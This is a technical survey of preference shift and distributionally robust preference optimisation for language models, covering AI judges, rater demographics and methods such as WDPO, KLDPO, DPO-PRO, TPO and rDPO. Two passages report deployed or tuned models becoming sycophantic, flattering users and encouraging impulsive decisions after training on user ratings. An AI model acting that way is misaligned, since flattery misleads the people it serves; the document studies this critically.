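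Telling an LLM judge about a rater's demographics doesn't reliably help it predict that rater's judgements. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) found that this information improved instruction-tuned judges' predictions for white people and men but worsened them for women and for Black and Asian people, with the worst results for Black women. The effects were small, and the pattern disappeared for judgements of politeness. Judges without instruction tuning made better predictions for nearly every group when given demographics, which fits the suspicion that tuning narrows the range of people a model can stand in for.

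AI judges also match preference labels more often when the labels came from an AI. Galatolo and Beloucif used Qwen 3 14B to relabel three datasets. It matched 89.9% of the labels in Nectar and 71.2% in UltraFeedback, both labelled by GPT-4, but only 47.2% in HH-RLHF, which was labelled by people. Noise in HH-RLHF limits how high any judge can score, but 47.2% is below the 50% expected from random guessing. Galatolo and Beloucif also report that different AI judges usually picked the same winner when comparing two trained models, but this is weak evidence that the judges are right if they share the same mistakes.

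On some tasks, an AI judge agrees with people about as well as another person does. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) compared a judge with three human annotators on 50 samples from each of three test environments. The judge's agreement with the annotators was 0.786, and a held-out annotator's agreement with the other two was 0.807. The judge ordered the answers much as people did but gave lower scores in two of the environments. Lower scores do not harm DPO if the offset is the same for both answers in a pair.

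### Context and time

One person can want different answers on different occasions. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, gives expertise, urgency and stress as reasons. A programmer fixing a live system wants a different explanation from one who is learning the language. If the prompt mentions the emergency, the difference is only prompt shift, and a policy can learn to respond to it. But if the programmer types the same question in both situations, the difference is preference shift, and the text doesn't show which answer they want. The argument is convincing, but Gârbacea doesn't measure how often this happens.

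What people say they want from AI is fairly stable over time. Between the end of 2023 and September 2025, the share of returning PRISM participants who used language models daily rose from 5.3% to 32.3%. Yet when Kirk and colleagues showed them the descriptions of good AI behaviour they had written in 2023, 92% agreed that these still reflected their preferences. Only the wish for personalised guidance became significantly more common, rising from 42.2% to 49.8% of participants. The 92% figure may overstate how stable preferences are, since people may be reluctant to disown their own words, and they can keep the same broad principles while changing how they judge particular answers.

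A better test is whether the same people still prefer a policy trained on the old judgements, and they did. A Llama 3.1 8B model tuned with DPO on the pooled 2023 preferences scored 4.33 points higher out of 100 than the same model without that tuning. Much of the advantage came from longer answers, so the result is evidence that a preference for length lasted two years, but weaker evidence about subtler preferences.

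The best-known failure in a deployed system began on 25 April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT and the model became noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, the company explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The small group of users who tried the model in a live test before the release had seemed to like it.

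The main problem in this case was a poor training signal. The ratings came from ChatGPT's own users, so the raters and the users were the same population. The ratings recorded whether a single answer pleased someone at the time, while OpenAI wanted a model that would serve people well over many conversations. The case counts as preference shift only in the sense that people judge an answer differently in the moment and on reflection. OpenAI published no measurements separating the effect of that difference from the effect of weighting the rewards badly.

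*PRISM-X* found the same tendency under controlled conditions. Preference tuning raised the models' sycophancy by 0.50 points on a ten-point scale. With length and other traits held constant, each additional point of sycophancy was associated with a rating 2.25 points higher out of 100. Collecting more ratings of this kind, even from a representative sample of users, would reinforce sycophancy.

### From disagreement to lost reward

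Two groups can have different preferences without either losing much reward under a policy trained on the other's. Measuring the loss requires a crossed experiment, in which researchers train a separate policy on each group's preferences and both groups then judge both policies on the same prompts. A group's loss is how much it prefers its own policy to the other group's. None of the studies here includes the whole experiment, but several include parts of it.

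Ali and colleagues tuned seven models with DPO on equal amounts of feedback from contrasting groups. Models tuned on liberal, white and female participants' ratings scored 5.0, 4.7 and 3.4 percentage points better on emotional awareness or toxicity than models tuned on conservative, Black and male participants' ratings, respectively. These scores measure behaviour against a common standard, so they don't show whether conservatives, for example, would be less satisfied with the model tuned on liberals' ratings.

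In the original PRISM study, Kirk and colleagues let samples of US participants choose a favourite from the existing models, then measured how well that choice suited everyone else. When 100 white participants chose, non-white participants were worse off than when a representative 100 chose, even though the population as a whole did slightly better. An average over all users would have hidden the loss. No choice could have suited everybody, since even the most popular model, shown alongside three random others, was the favourite only 45% of the time. However, choosing among finished models is much coarser than training one, so DPO may not produce losses of the same size.

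Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, measured a loss from training itself, but on people's ratings of four coffees. They trained a policy on one simulated comparison per person and scored it on held-out ratings. For each group, they divided the average rating under the best single policy for that group by the average rating under the trained policy. With one policy for everybody, the worst-served group had a ratio of 1.28, meaning its average rating was about 78% of what it could have been. With a policy that was given each person's group memberships, the ratio fell to 1.08, or about 93%. The shared policy came from a different training method, and coffee is a simpler product than conversation.

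*PRISM-X* comes closest for language models, because it trained policies with DPO and had the people who supplied the preference data judge them. Kirk and colleagues trained one policy on everyone's pooled preferences and another that also learned an adjustment for each participant. Participants rated the personalised policy only 1.46 points higher out of 100. In the opening round, where they picked their favourite of four answers, they chose the personalised policy's answer in about 53% of the cases where the favourite came from one of these two policies. Pooling the preferences of people from dozens of countries did them surprisingly little harm, at least compared with what this method of personalisation could recover. But the pool included every participant's own preferences, so a group missing from the training data could fare much worse.

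## Training against the worst nearby data distribution

A developer may know that users' preferences will differ from the judges' without knowing how. Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) lets the developer train without that knowledge, by choosing a set of data distributions close to the training data and looking for the policy with the lowest loss under the worst of them. Xu and colleagues applied DRO to preference shift in DPO and derived two algorithms, Wasserstein DPO (WDPO) and Kullback-Leibler DPO (KLDPO). The survey *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares the approach to robust control, which guards against errors in a model of how a system moves from one state to the next. Here the preference data take the place of that model.

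### The min-max objective

Write z = (x, y₁, y₂, c) for one record: a prompt, two answers and a label. Let ℓ(z; θ) be the DPO loss on that record for a policy with parameters θ, and let P be the training distribution. Plain DPO minimises the average of ℓ under P. Robust DPO solves

min over θ of [ max over Q with D(Q, P) ≤ ρ of E_Q[ℓ(z; θ)] ]

The ambiguity set contains every distribution Q within radius ρ, where D measures the distance between distributions. We can imagine an opponent who sees the developer's policy and then picks the distribution in the set that gives the policy the highest loss.

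Suppose that 76% of the training judgements on the stressed worker's two answers favour comfort, and that the ambiguity set contains every population in which between 34% and 76% favour it. Plain DPO matches the training share, so its implied probability of preferring comfort is 76%. Its average loss is 0.551 in the training population but 1.035 in the worst case, where 34% favour comfort. A policy with an implied probability of 50% has a loss of 0.693 in every population. Moving away from 50% in either direction raises the loss for some population in the set, so 50% is the robust choice.

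An implied probability of 50% means a margin of zero, as the reference policy has on every pair. The robust policy in this example has therefore learned nothing from the comparisons. It doesn't switch to practical advice, because the opponent could then pick the population that wants comfort. The reference policy's loss is log 2, or 0.693, under any data distribution, and a wide enough ambiguity set pushes the robust policy back towards the reference policy.

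Xu and colleagues use sets that cover whole records, so the opponent may change the prompts, the answers or the labels, and will make whichever change does the most damage. Kim and colleagues let the opponent change only the labels. D determines which changes count as small. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of optimisation models, points out that the shift a method guards against depends on the kind of set as well as its radius.

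### WDPO: moving the records

The Wasserstein distance measures how much work it takes to reshape one distribution into another, as if each were a pile of material. The developer first chooses a distance d(z, z′) between individual records. The practical algorithm is based on the squared Wasserstein distance of order 2, which is the smallest possible average of d(z, z′)² over all ways of matching the records in P to the records in Q.

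With this set, the opponent can create records that the dataset doesn't contain. Suppose reversing a label counts as a move of distance 1 and ρ = 0.1. The budget for squared distance is then 0.01, which is enough to reverse 1% of the labels or to move the text of every record by 0.1. Reversing a label raises the loss by the margin m, from −log σ(m) to −log σ(−m), so the opponent would reverse the labels that the policy fits with the largest margins.

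Finding the worst distribution of this kind for a language model is impractical. Xu and colleagues instead use a result by Rui Gao, Chen and Kleywegt (2022), which replaces the inner maximum with a penalty. The reasoning is simple for small moves. If each record i can move by a small vector δᵢ, its loss rises by about ∇_z ℓ(zᵢ) · δᵢ. With an average squared move of at most ρ², the largest possible rise in the average loss is

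ρ · √( (1/n) Σ ‖∇_z ℓ(zᵢ; θ)‖² )

The gradient here is with respect to the input z, so it measures how sensitive the loss is to small changes in the record. The WDPO algorithm then runs as follows:

1. Start from the preference data, a reference policy, an initial policy and a robustness setting ρ₀.
2. Compute the ordinary DPO loss.
3. Compute the penalty, which is ρ₀ times the square root of the mean squared input gradient.
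4. Add the penalty to the DPO loss.
5. Take a gradient step on θ to reduce the total, and return to step 2 until training converges.

Step 5 requires the gradient of a quantity that already contains a gradient, which makes WDPO considerably more expensive than DPO.

The algorithm departs from the exact objective in several ways. The theorem behind the penalty assumes a radius that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons. This suits sampling error but not preference shift, which more data does not reduce. Xu and colleagues instead treat ρ₀ as a free setting and use values from 0.005 to 100 in different experiments, so it no longer measures how far the ambiguity set reaches.

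Text also has no gradient because it consists of discrete tokens, so the implementation takes the gradient at the output of the embedding layer, where each token has become a list of numbers. The opponent can change these numbers, possibly to values that correspond to no real text, but not the labels. The approximation itself leaves out label changes. Small moves raise the loss in proportion to ρ, while label reversals raise it in proportion to ρ², as the 1% in the example shows. With ρ of order 1/√n, the reversals contribute about 1/n, which is the size of the error term that the theorem ignores.

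The last departure is that Xu and colleagues drop the square root. Large models train on small batches on each processor, which makes the root of an average noisy, so they add ρ₀‖∇_z ℓ(zᵢ; θ)‖² to each record's loss instead. They justify this by the inequality √x ≤ x, which holds only when x is at least 1. If the mean squared gradient were 0.04, the original penalty would be 0.2ρ₀ and the replacement would be 0.04ρ₀, which is a fifth of the original, not an upper bound on it.

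As implemented, WDPO therefore makes the loss less sensitive to small changes in the input, but it doesn't account for changes in which answer people prefer. It could still help indirectly under preference shift, because a strong penalty can pull the policy back towards the reference policy. By the chain rule, the penalty on a pair is proportional to σ(−m)²‖∇_z m‖², which is zero for the reference policy because its margin m is zero for every input. But the factor σ(−m)² also shrinks as the policy fits a pair more firmly, so the penalty can also favour a less cautious policy. The formula alone doesn't settle which effect is stronger. Jian and Yang avoid some of this ambiguity by using one set for label reversals and another for changes to the prompt's embedding.

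### KLDPO: reweighting the records

KLDPO measures distance by the KL divergence of Q from P. This divergence is infinite if Q contains any record that P does not, so the opponent can only change how much weight each existing record gets. Xu and colleagues show that the worst weights have a simple form:

weight of record i ∝ (its weight in the data) · exp(ℓ(zᵢ; θ)/λ)

The temperature λ depends on the radius. A larger radius gives a smaller λ, which concentrates the weight on the records with the highest losses. The practical algorithm skips the radius and lets the developer set the temperature directly, under the name τ:

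1. Start from the preference data, a reference policy, an initial policy and a temperature τ.
2. Compute the DPO loss of each record.
3. Subtract the mean loss, divide by τ, take the exponential, and scale the results so that they add up to one. These are the weights.
4. Compute the weighted average of the losses.
5. Take a gradient step on θ to reduce it, and return to step 2.

Subtracting the mean multiplies every weight by the same factor, so it has no effect after scaling.

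The table shows the weights for four pairs with invented losses. A loss of 1.5 means the policy gives the judge's choice a probability of e^(−1.5), or 22%.

| Pair | Loss | Policy's probability for the judge's choice | Weight in plain DPO | Weight, τ = 1 | Weight, τ = 0.5 | Weight, τ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 82% | 25% | 12.8% | 5.1% | under 0.01% |
| B | 0.5 | 61% | 25% | 17.2% | 9.3% | under 0.01% |
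| C | 0.8 | 45% | 25% | 23.2% | 16.9% | 0.1% |
| D | 1.5 | 22% | 25% | 46.8% | 68.7% | 99.9% |
| Weighted average loss | | | 0.75 | 1.00 | 1.22 | 1.50 |
| KL divergence from equal weights | | | 0 | 0.13 | 0.45 | 1.38 |

For τ = 1, the exponentials of the four losses are 1.22, 1.65, 2.23 and 4.48, which add up to 9.58. Pair D's weight is therefore 4.48/9.58, or 46.8%. At τ = 0.1, the other three pairs would have almost no effect on training.

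KLDPO's weights depend only on the losses, so it increases the weight of pair D whether the pair records a minority's real preference, a mistake by the judge, or a choice between two answers that were hard to tell apart.

With τ fixed, the radius of the ambiguity set can still change as the losses change. Suppose training halves all four losses while τ stays at 0.5. The ratios ℓ/τ then match those in the τ = 1 column, so the KL divergence falls from 0.45 to 0.13 and the ambiguity set shrinks. An exact method with a fixed radius would have lowered τ to compensate.

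Xu and colleagues also compute the weights within each batch rather than over the whole dataset, after pooling the losses from all processors to reduce noise. This limits how much weight a rare judgement can receive. If one record in a thousand expresses the judgement and a batch holds 64 records, as in their smaller experiments, about 94% of batches contain no such record. Even if the judgement received all the weight in the remaining batches, its average weight over training would be about 6%. Computing weights over the whole dataset would remove this limit.

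### Minority judgements and missing ones

We can work out exactly how far KLDPO moves a policy in the ideal case of unlimited data, a fully flexible policy and weights computed over the whole dataset. Let s be the share of judges who prefer y₁ to y₂, and q the policy's implied probability of that preference. The loss is −log q on the records that favour y₁ and −log(1 − q) on the others. If each gradient step holds the weights fixed, KLDPO minimises τ times the logarithm of the average of exp(ℓ/τ). For one pair, this amounts to minimising

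s · q^(−1/τ) + (1 − s) · (1 − q)^(−1/τ)

Setting the derivative to zero gives

log(q/(1 − q)) = [τ/(1 + τ)] · log(s/(1 − s))

Plain DPO gives the same equation without the factor τ/(1 + τ). KLDPO therefore shrinks the log-odds of every preference by the same proportion. If the judges' choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, the shrunken preferences do too, and the result holds for all pairs at once. KLDPO produces the same policy as plain DPO with β multiplied by (1 + τ)/τ. For example, KLDPO with β = 0.1 and τ = 1 matches DPO with β = 0.2. The exact version with a fixed radius has the same property, with λ in place of τ.

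In the stressed worker's case, 24% of the judgements favour practical advice. At the optimum, KLDPO raises their weight to 36% with τ = 1 and to 47% with τ = 0.1. The weight approaches 50% as τ goes to zero but never passes it. Minority judgements can therefore make the policy less confident but cannot reverse its preference. Even if most users in deployment want practical advice, a policy trained with KLDPO still offers comfort more often than the reference policy, though less often than one trained with DPO.

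Actual training falls well short of this ideal because datasets usually have one label per pair, batches are small, and developers stop before convergence. Even so, the result is a good reason to compare KLDPO with plain DPO at several values of β, since part of any benefit may come from staying closer to the reference policy.

KLDPO cannot help users who want the practical answer if no judge chose it, because the formula multiplies each record's weight in the data by a positive number, so a weight of zero stays at zero. With one label per pair, even a common preference is missing from most pairs. KLDPO can then only raise the weight of similar pairs on which a judge did choose the practical answer, and rely on the policy to generalise from them. This is impossible if the dataset was collected entirely from people who like comfort, because it has no such pairs.

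The exact Wasserstein set does better on this point, because reversing a label creates the missing judgement and moves the record only a finite distance. However, *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* warns that the chosen distance between records may not match what people consider similar. Reversing a label moves a record the same distance whether many people might hold the new preference or nobody would. WDPO as implemented never reverses a label, so in practice neither algorithm can supply a preference that the judges did not express.

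### Two other distances

Sahu and Wells (2026), in *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward*, apply DRO to a different training method called REBEL, which Zhaolin Gao and colleagues introduced in 2024. REBEL works in rounds. In each round, the current policy π_t writes two new answers to each prompt, and a reward function scores them. Training then minimises

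( (1/η) · [ log(π(y₁|x)/π_t(y₁|x)) − log(π(y₂|x)/π_t(y₂|x)) ] − [ r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ] )²

The first bracket is the change in the policy's log-odds between the two answers, and η controls how far the policy moves in one round. REBEL fits the size of the reward gap, whereas DPO uses only which answer won each comparison. REBEL therefore needs a reward function, usually a model trained on earlier preference data, and inherits that model's mistakes about what users want.

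The robust version, DRO-REBEL, replaces the average of these squared errors with the worst average over an ambiguity set. For Wasserstein and KL sets, Sahu and Wells largely reuse the approximations in WDPO and KLDPO. They add a set based on the χ² divergence, which is the average over the data of (Q/P − 1)². The worst weights are then proportional to how far each loss exceeds a threshold, and records below the threshold get no weight. Above the threshold, the weights grow linearly with the loss, whereas KL weights grow exponentially. With a radius of 0.25, the four pairs in the table would get weights of 10.7%, 18.5%, 26.3% and 44.4%.

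To find the threshold, the algorithm minimises a one-dimensional function of c:

c + √( (2ρ/n) Σ max(ℓᵢ − c, 0)² )

The printed formula has 2ρ where the standard one has 1 + 2ρ. When ρ is below one half, the printed formula has no minimum, because it falls without limit as c decreases. The implementation searches a finite list of candidates, so it always returns an answer, but for small values of ρ that answer depends on where the list ends. The χ² results are therefore evidence about a particular way of emphasising high losses rather than about a set with a known radius.

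Mandal and colleagues use the total-variation distance, which is the share of probability that must move to turn one distribution into the other. The opponent takes weight from the records with the lowest losses and gives it to the one with the highest loss. With a radius of 0.2, pair A would fall from 25% to 5%, pair D would rise to 45%, and the other two would stay the same. The algorithm solves for these weights on each batch, then takes a weighted gradient step.

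The method is meant for prompt shift, but the DPO version weights whole records. A record can have a high loss because its prompt is unusual or because its judge disagreed with the majority, and the method treats both cases alike. The two-stage version separates them more clearly. It first fits a reward model with the same kind of weights, then trains the policy with extra weight on the prompts where the policy's learned reward minus the KL penalty is lowest. The reward model stays fixed in the second stage, so that stage guards only against prompt shift.

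Preference data determine each prompt's rewards only up to a constant. This constant is harmless in ordinary training, but in the second stage it helps determine which prompts count as the worst. A prompt could get extra weight because its constant happens to be low, even if the policy answers it well.

### How much data the robust policy needs

Xu and colleagues prove how quickly the parameters learned from n comparisons approach the robust optimum, the parameters that the exact objective would give with unlimited data. Their two main assumptions are that the policy is log-linear with d features and that the data have coverage, meaning that the compared answers differ along every direction in feature space. Without coverage, the comparisons could not determine all the weights in θ.

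Coverage has to hold for every distribution in the ambiguity set, including the worst one the opponent can choose, so it becomes harder to satisfy as the set grows. In the τ = 0.1 column of the table, almost all the weight is on pair D, and a single pair gives information about only one direction.

Under these assumptions, the squared distance between the learned parameters and the robust optimum is at most a constant times n^(−1/2) with high probability, for both WDPO and KLDPO. The bound on the distance itself shrinks as n^(−1/4), more slowly than the n^(−1/2) bound for plain DPO. Halving the error bound therefore takes 16 times as many comparisons for robust DPO and 4 times as many for plain DPO.

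For KLDPO, the constant also contains exp(L/λ), where L is the largest possible loss and λ the lowest temperature allowed. The number of comparisons needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to this factor, which for L = 1.5 is about 4.5 when λ = 1 and about 3.3 million when λ = 0.1. The bound may be very pessimistic, but it makes sense that accuracy suffers when a few extreme records determine the loss.

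The proof for WDPO has three steps:

1. For a given θ, the robust loss computed from the data is close to the true robust loss, with an error of order n^(−1/2).
2. The learned parameters minimise the loss computed from the data, so their true robust loss is at most twice that error above the minimum.
3. The robust loss curves upwards in every direction, so a policy with nearly the lowest loss must have parameters near the optimum. The loss grows with the square of the distance, which turns n^(−1/2) into n^(−1/4).

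Sahu and Wells point out a gap between the first two steps of the proof. The first step holds for a θ fixed before anyone sees the data, but the second applies it to the learned parameters, which depend on the data. Training searches over many policies for one with a low loss on the data, so it may find one whose loss is low by luck. Similarly, a fair coin shows eight or more heads in ten tosses only about 5% of the time, but if a hundred fair coins are each tossed ten times, at least one will almost certainly do so. The proof therefore needs a bound that holds for all policies at once. The same problem affects an auxiliary variable that the proof uses to describe the worst distribution.

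They also object that the bound appears not to depend on the number of features d. It does depend on d, through the coverage constant. Each feature vector has length at most 1, so the squared length of the difference between two of them is at most 4. This total is spread over d directions, so the least covered direction gets at most 4/d, and the guarantee weakens as d grows.

The gap looks repairable. Sahu and Wells fill it for DRO-REBEL by checking a fine grid of policies and showing that the loss changes little between grid points, which adds a factor that depends on d and log n but keeps the n^(−1/4) rate. A similar argument should work for DPO, whose loss is also bounded and smooth under the assumptions of Xu and colleagues. The criticism is correct, but it probably changes the theorem's constants rather than its rate.

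Sahu and Wells then use a more refined argument to prove a faster rate for DRO-REBEL with the Wasserstein and KL sets. The squared error shrinks as d/n, up to logarithmic factors, where n is the number of records in one round. This matches the rate for non-robust training. The result requires further technical conditions, including some noise in the observed rewards for the KL set. For the χ² set, which did best in their experiments, they prove only the slower rate.

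Their introduction says that the same method gives the faster rate for WDPO and KLDPO, but their discussion and conclusion present this only as a conjecture for DPO losses. One reason to expect a difference is that REBEL's squared error has the same curvature everywhere, whereas the DPO loss flattens as margins grow. Whether robust DPO can learn as quickly as plain DPO remains open.

All these rates describe exact solutions of the exact objectives, so they don't cover WDPO's gradient penalty or KLDPO's weights within each batch. The theorem in Mandal and colleagues is closer to what their algorithm does. It shows that about 1/ε² training steps, each on a batch of about 1/ε² records, bring the robust DPO loss to within ε of its minimum on average. The batches must be large because the worst weights within a batch of b records give an estimate of the worst weights overall with a bias of order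 √(log b/b). This theorem bounds the loss, whereas the others concern the parameters.

### Distance to the robust optimum and deployed reward

None of these results bounds the reward that users get in deployment. The robust optimum depends only on the training distribution and the ambiguity set, not on those users' actual preferences, so a policy can converge to it quickly and still serve them badly.

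DRO's one guarantee about deployment is that if the deployed distribution lies inside the ambiguity set, the policy's average DPO loss under it is no higher than the worst-case loss over the set. But the untrained reference policy already has a loss of 0.693 under any distribution, so the guarantee has little value unless the worst-case loss is well below that. The loss is also measured on pairs of answers like those in the dataset, while users judge the answers that the trained policy writes.

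The earlier two-answer example shows how large the remaining shortfall can be. With β = 0.5, plain DPO earned a reward of only 0.234 after the majority preference reversed. KLDPO with τ = 1 effectively doubles β, so it produces the training population's favourite 69% of the time instead of 83% and earns 0.348, still below the reference policy's 0.5. If preferences had not changed, KLDPO would have earned 0.652 and DPO 0.766. A faster convergence rate would bring a policy trained on limited data to 0.348 sooner, but it would not raise that figure.

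## Training against changed or mistaken labels only

WDPO and KLDPO guard against changes to the prompts and answers as well as the labels. Other methods let only the labels vary. Some prepare the policy for users who would judge the answers differently, while others try to undo mistakes in the labels. These aims can conflict, because a label that contradicts the policy may be a mistake or a minority's real preference.

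### Why vary only the labels

Kim and colleagues argue that guarding against every change in the data makes training too cautious. An opponent who can alter whole records may put weight on prompts and answers that almost never occur, and the policy then performs worse on common ones to limit its loss on the rare ones. Developers also have less reason to doubt the prompts and answers, since they choose the prompts and usually generate the answers with the reference policy. Labels remain uncertain however many the developer collects, because people are subjective and inconsistent, and AI judges make errors.

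*Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health* (Kim, Verma and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a maternal health programme whose staff can make only a limited number of calls each week. A language model turns an instruction such as "prioritize older individuals" into a formula for deciding whom to call. A judge comparing two formulas has to interpret the vague instruction and predict who would get the calls under each. Better prompts would not remove much of the uncertainty in these judgements.

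The argument is weaker for deployment, because developers don't control what users ask, and a method that varies only the labels offers no protection against prompt shift. It can also be too cautious, because the opponent gets a separate budget for every pair. The opponent can shift the label on one pair towards comfort and the label on a nearly identical pair towards practical advice, even though there may be no real population with both preferences.

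### DPO-PRO and divided opinion

DPO-PRO, the method that Kim and colleagues propose, starts from q, the share of judges who prefer y₁ to y₂. For each pair, the opponent may replace q with any p that satisfies

(p − q)² / (q(1 − q)) ≤ ρ

Let m be the policy's margin for y₁ over y₂. The loss is larger by m when the label favours y₂, so on average it is

−log σ(m) + (1 − p) · m

This is a straight line in p, so the opponent does the most damage at one end of the allowed range, moving p away from the answer the policy favours:

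p̂ = q − √(ρq(1 − q)) if m > 0, and p̂ = q + √(ρq(1 − q)) if m < 0

with p̂ clipped to stay between 0 and 1. If q = 0.7 and ρ = 0.1, the square root is 0.145. A policy that already favours y₁ trains as if only 55.5% of judges preferred it, while a policy that favours y₂ trains as if 84.5% preferred y₁.

Each training step uses the ordinary DPO gradient with p̂ in place of q. This gives the exact gradient of the robust loss and adds almost no computation. Unlike KLDPO's weights, the worst case for a pair depends only on that pair, so small batches do not distort it.

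Putting p̂ into the loss gives plain DPO plus a penalty of √(ρq(1 − q)) · |m|, or slightly less where clipping applies. The penalty discourages confidence, most strongly where the judges are divided. For a flexible policy, a prompt with two answers and ρ = 0.1, the implied probability at q = 0.7 settles at 55.5% instead of 70%, which cuts the margin by about three quarters, from 0.85 to 0.22. At q = 0.95, the margin falls by about a third, from 2.94 to 2.00. If the opponent could push p̂ past one half, the best margin is zero, so the policy learns nothing from pairs with q between about 35% and 65%.

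The penalty never makes the policy favour the minority's answer. In the stressed worker's case, where 76% of the training judgements favour comfort, DPO-PRO with ρ = 0.1 lowers the policy's implied probability to 62%. ρ would have to be about 0.97 to include a user population in which only 34% favour comfort, which is nearly ten times the largest value Kim and colleagues tested. The margin is already zero once ρ reaches about 0.37.

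With a single yes-or-no label per pair, q is 0 or 1, the penalty vanishes, and DPO-PRO becomes plain DPO. Kim and colleagues suggest estimating q by averaging several annotators' votes, querying an AI judge repeatedly, or converting a reward model's scores into probabilities. Only the annotators' votes directly measure disagreement between people. An AI judge's score reflects the judge's own uncertainty, so it may be 95% for one answer when people are evenly split between the two.

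Another option is to replace every label of 1 with 1 − ε and every 0 with ε. This restores a penalty, but it is equally strong for every pair, so it no longer singles out the pairs on which people disagree.

*Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* (2026) extends the same idea to longer lists of answers. It trains against the worst nearby distribution of full rankings, including rankings of answers that the current policy generates during training.

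### TPO's limit on the margin

The label part of TPO, the method of Jian and Yang, works with single labels. The opponent may reverse each recorded label with a probability of up to ρ. A reversal raises the loss by m, so the opponent uses it only when m is positive, and the loss becomes

−log σ(m) + ρ · max(m, 0)

where m is now the margin in favour of the recorded winner. The slope for positive m is ρ − 1/(1 + e^m), which is zero at

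m* = log((1 − ρ)/ρ)

For ρ = 0.05, the target margin is log 19, or about 2.94, which corresponds to an implied probability of 95% for the judge's choice under the policy. The target shrinks as ρ grows and is zero once ρ reaches 0.5. Plain DPO has no such target for single labels, which is one cause of its over-optimisation.

Conservative DPO (cDPO), an older method that Eric Mitchell proposed in 2023, has nearly the same loss as TPO. It gives the recorded label a weight of 1 − ε and the reversed label a weight of ε. When the margin is positive and ε = ρ, the two losses are identical. When the policy contradicts the label, cDPO still weakens the push towards that label, but TPO does not.

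TPO's prompt part changes each prompt's embedding to raise the loss as much as possible within a limit, and leaves the answers unchanged. Its group part shifts weight, also within a limit, towards the groups of records with the highest losses.

### Treating labels as mistakes

To correct for label noise, Chowdhury and colleagues assume that the flip rate ε, the share of labels reversed at random, is known. Their method, rDPO, uses the loss

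[(1 − ε) · loss on the recorded label − ε · loss on the reversed label] / (1 − 2ε)

Averaged over the random reversals, this equals the DPO loss on the clean labels. The loss on the reversed label is larger by m, so we can also write it as

−log σ(m) − [ε/(1 − 2ε)] · m

TPO adds a multiple of the margin to the loss, which discourages large margins, to allow for labels that might change. rDPO encourages large margins by subtracting a multiple of the margin from the loss, to correct for random errors that have made the judges look more divided than they are.

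The correction works well when its assumption holds. Chowdhury and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large to write positive film reviews and reversed 40% of the preference labels at random. After 1,000 steps, rDPO's reviews had an average reward of 0.99, the same as DPO's with clean labels. With the noisy labels, DPO reached 0.88 and cDPO 0.83. However, rDPO needs roughly 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many comparisons as DPO needs with clean labels, which is 1.6 times as many for ε = 0.1 and 25 times as many for ε = 0.4. With one label per pair, a flexible policy can also lower the rDPO loss without limit by widening its margins, so early stopping or some other restraint matters more than for DPO.

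In practice, nobody knows the flip rate ε, so Chowdhury and colleagues tune it by cross-validation. But if the same judges label the validation data, those labels contain the same errors and disagreements as the training labels, so a value of ε that works well may not equal the rate of mistakes.

Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, avoid estimating a flip rate. Their method, Dr. DPO, minimises

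−β′ · log( average of exp(−ℓ/β′) )

where ℓ is the DPO loss on a record and β′ is a second setting, separate from β. This gives each record a weight proportional to exp(−ℓ/β′), so the records that the policy already fits well count for more. In their example, two records have losses of 0.1 and 1.0, and the second label was reversed. With β′ = 0.1, the weights are about 2 and 0.

Dr. DPO's formula selects the distribution with the highest log-likelihood, and so the lowest loss. Wu and colleagues describe this as optimising against the worst case, but it is the opposite. In the example, equal weights give an average loss of 0.55 and Dr. DPO's weights give 0.1, whereas a worst-case method would put more weight on the second record. The description has caused some confusion. Kim and colleagues, for instance, present KLDPO as an extension of Dr. DPO, although KLDPO's weights have the opposite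 sign in the exponent.

Discounting poorly fitted records, as Dr. DPO does, helps against randomly flipped labels. Wu and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B on HH-RLHF with 40% of the labels reversed. GPT-4 preferred Dr. DPO's answers to the dataset's chosen answers 61.65% of the time, compared with 53.54% for rDPO and 49.00% for DPO. Oddly, Dr. DPO's win rate was only 56.67% with no labels reversed, so these percentages are probably not precise enough to rank methods with similar scores.

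### Which records get more weight

The table shows how strongly one training step pushes the policy towards the recorded winner for four records with different margins. The policy gives the judge's choice a probability of 5% at a margin of −3 and 95% at a margin of 3. In the Dr. DPO and KLDPO rows, the four records form one batch.

| Method | m = −3 | m = −1 | m = 1 | m = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
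| DPO, or DPO-PRO with single labels | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.05 |
| TPO, label part (ρ = 0.1) | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.17 | −0.05 |
| rDPO (ε = 0.1) | 1.08 | 0.86 | 0.39 | 0.17 |
| Dr. DPO (β′ = 1) | 0.09 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.09 |
| KLDPO (τ = 1) | 2.95 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

rDPO adds the same amount, 0.125, to every record. In proportion, this helps the well-fitted records most, but the record that the policy contradicts most strongly still gets the largest push. TPO's negative value means that the margin has passed its target and training pulls it back.

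Dr. DPO and KLDPO differ most on the record with a margin of −3. KLDPO triples the push from that record, while Dr. DPO cuts it by about nine tenths. If τ equals β′, the two sets of weights are exact inverses, so multiplying them together gives plain DPO.

Some newer methods can reverse a label as well as discount it. Cho and colleagues treat each label as possibly clean, flipped or tied, and use the policy's own margin as evidence of which it is. Training then reinforces, reverses or neutralises the label accordingly. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026) propose RW-DPO in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, giving each label a reliability between 0 and 1. Most labels keep a reliability of exactly 1, but those that the policy strongly contradicts can fall to 0, and training then uses the opposite label.

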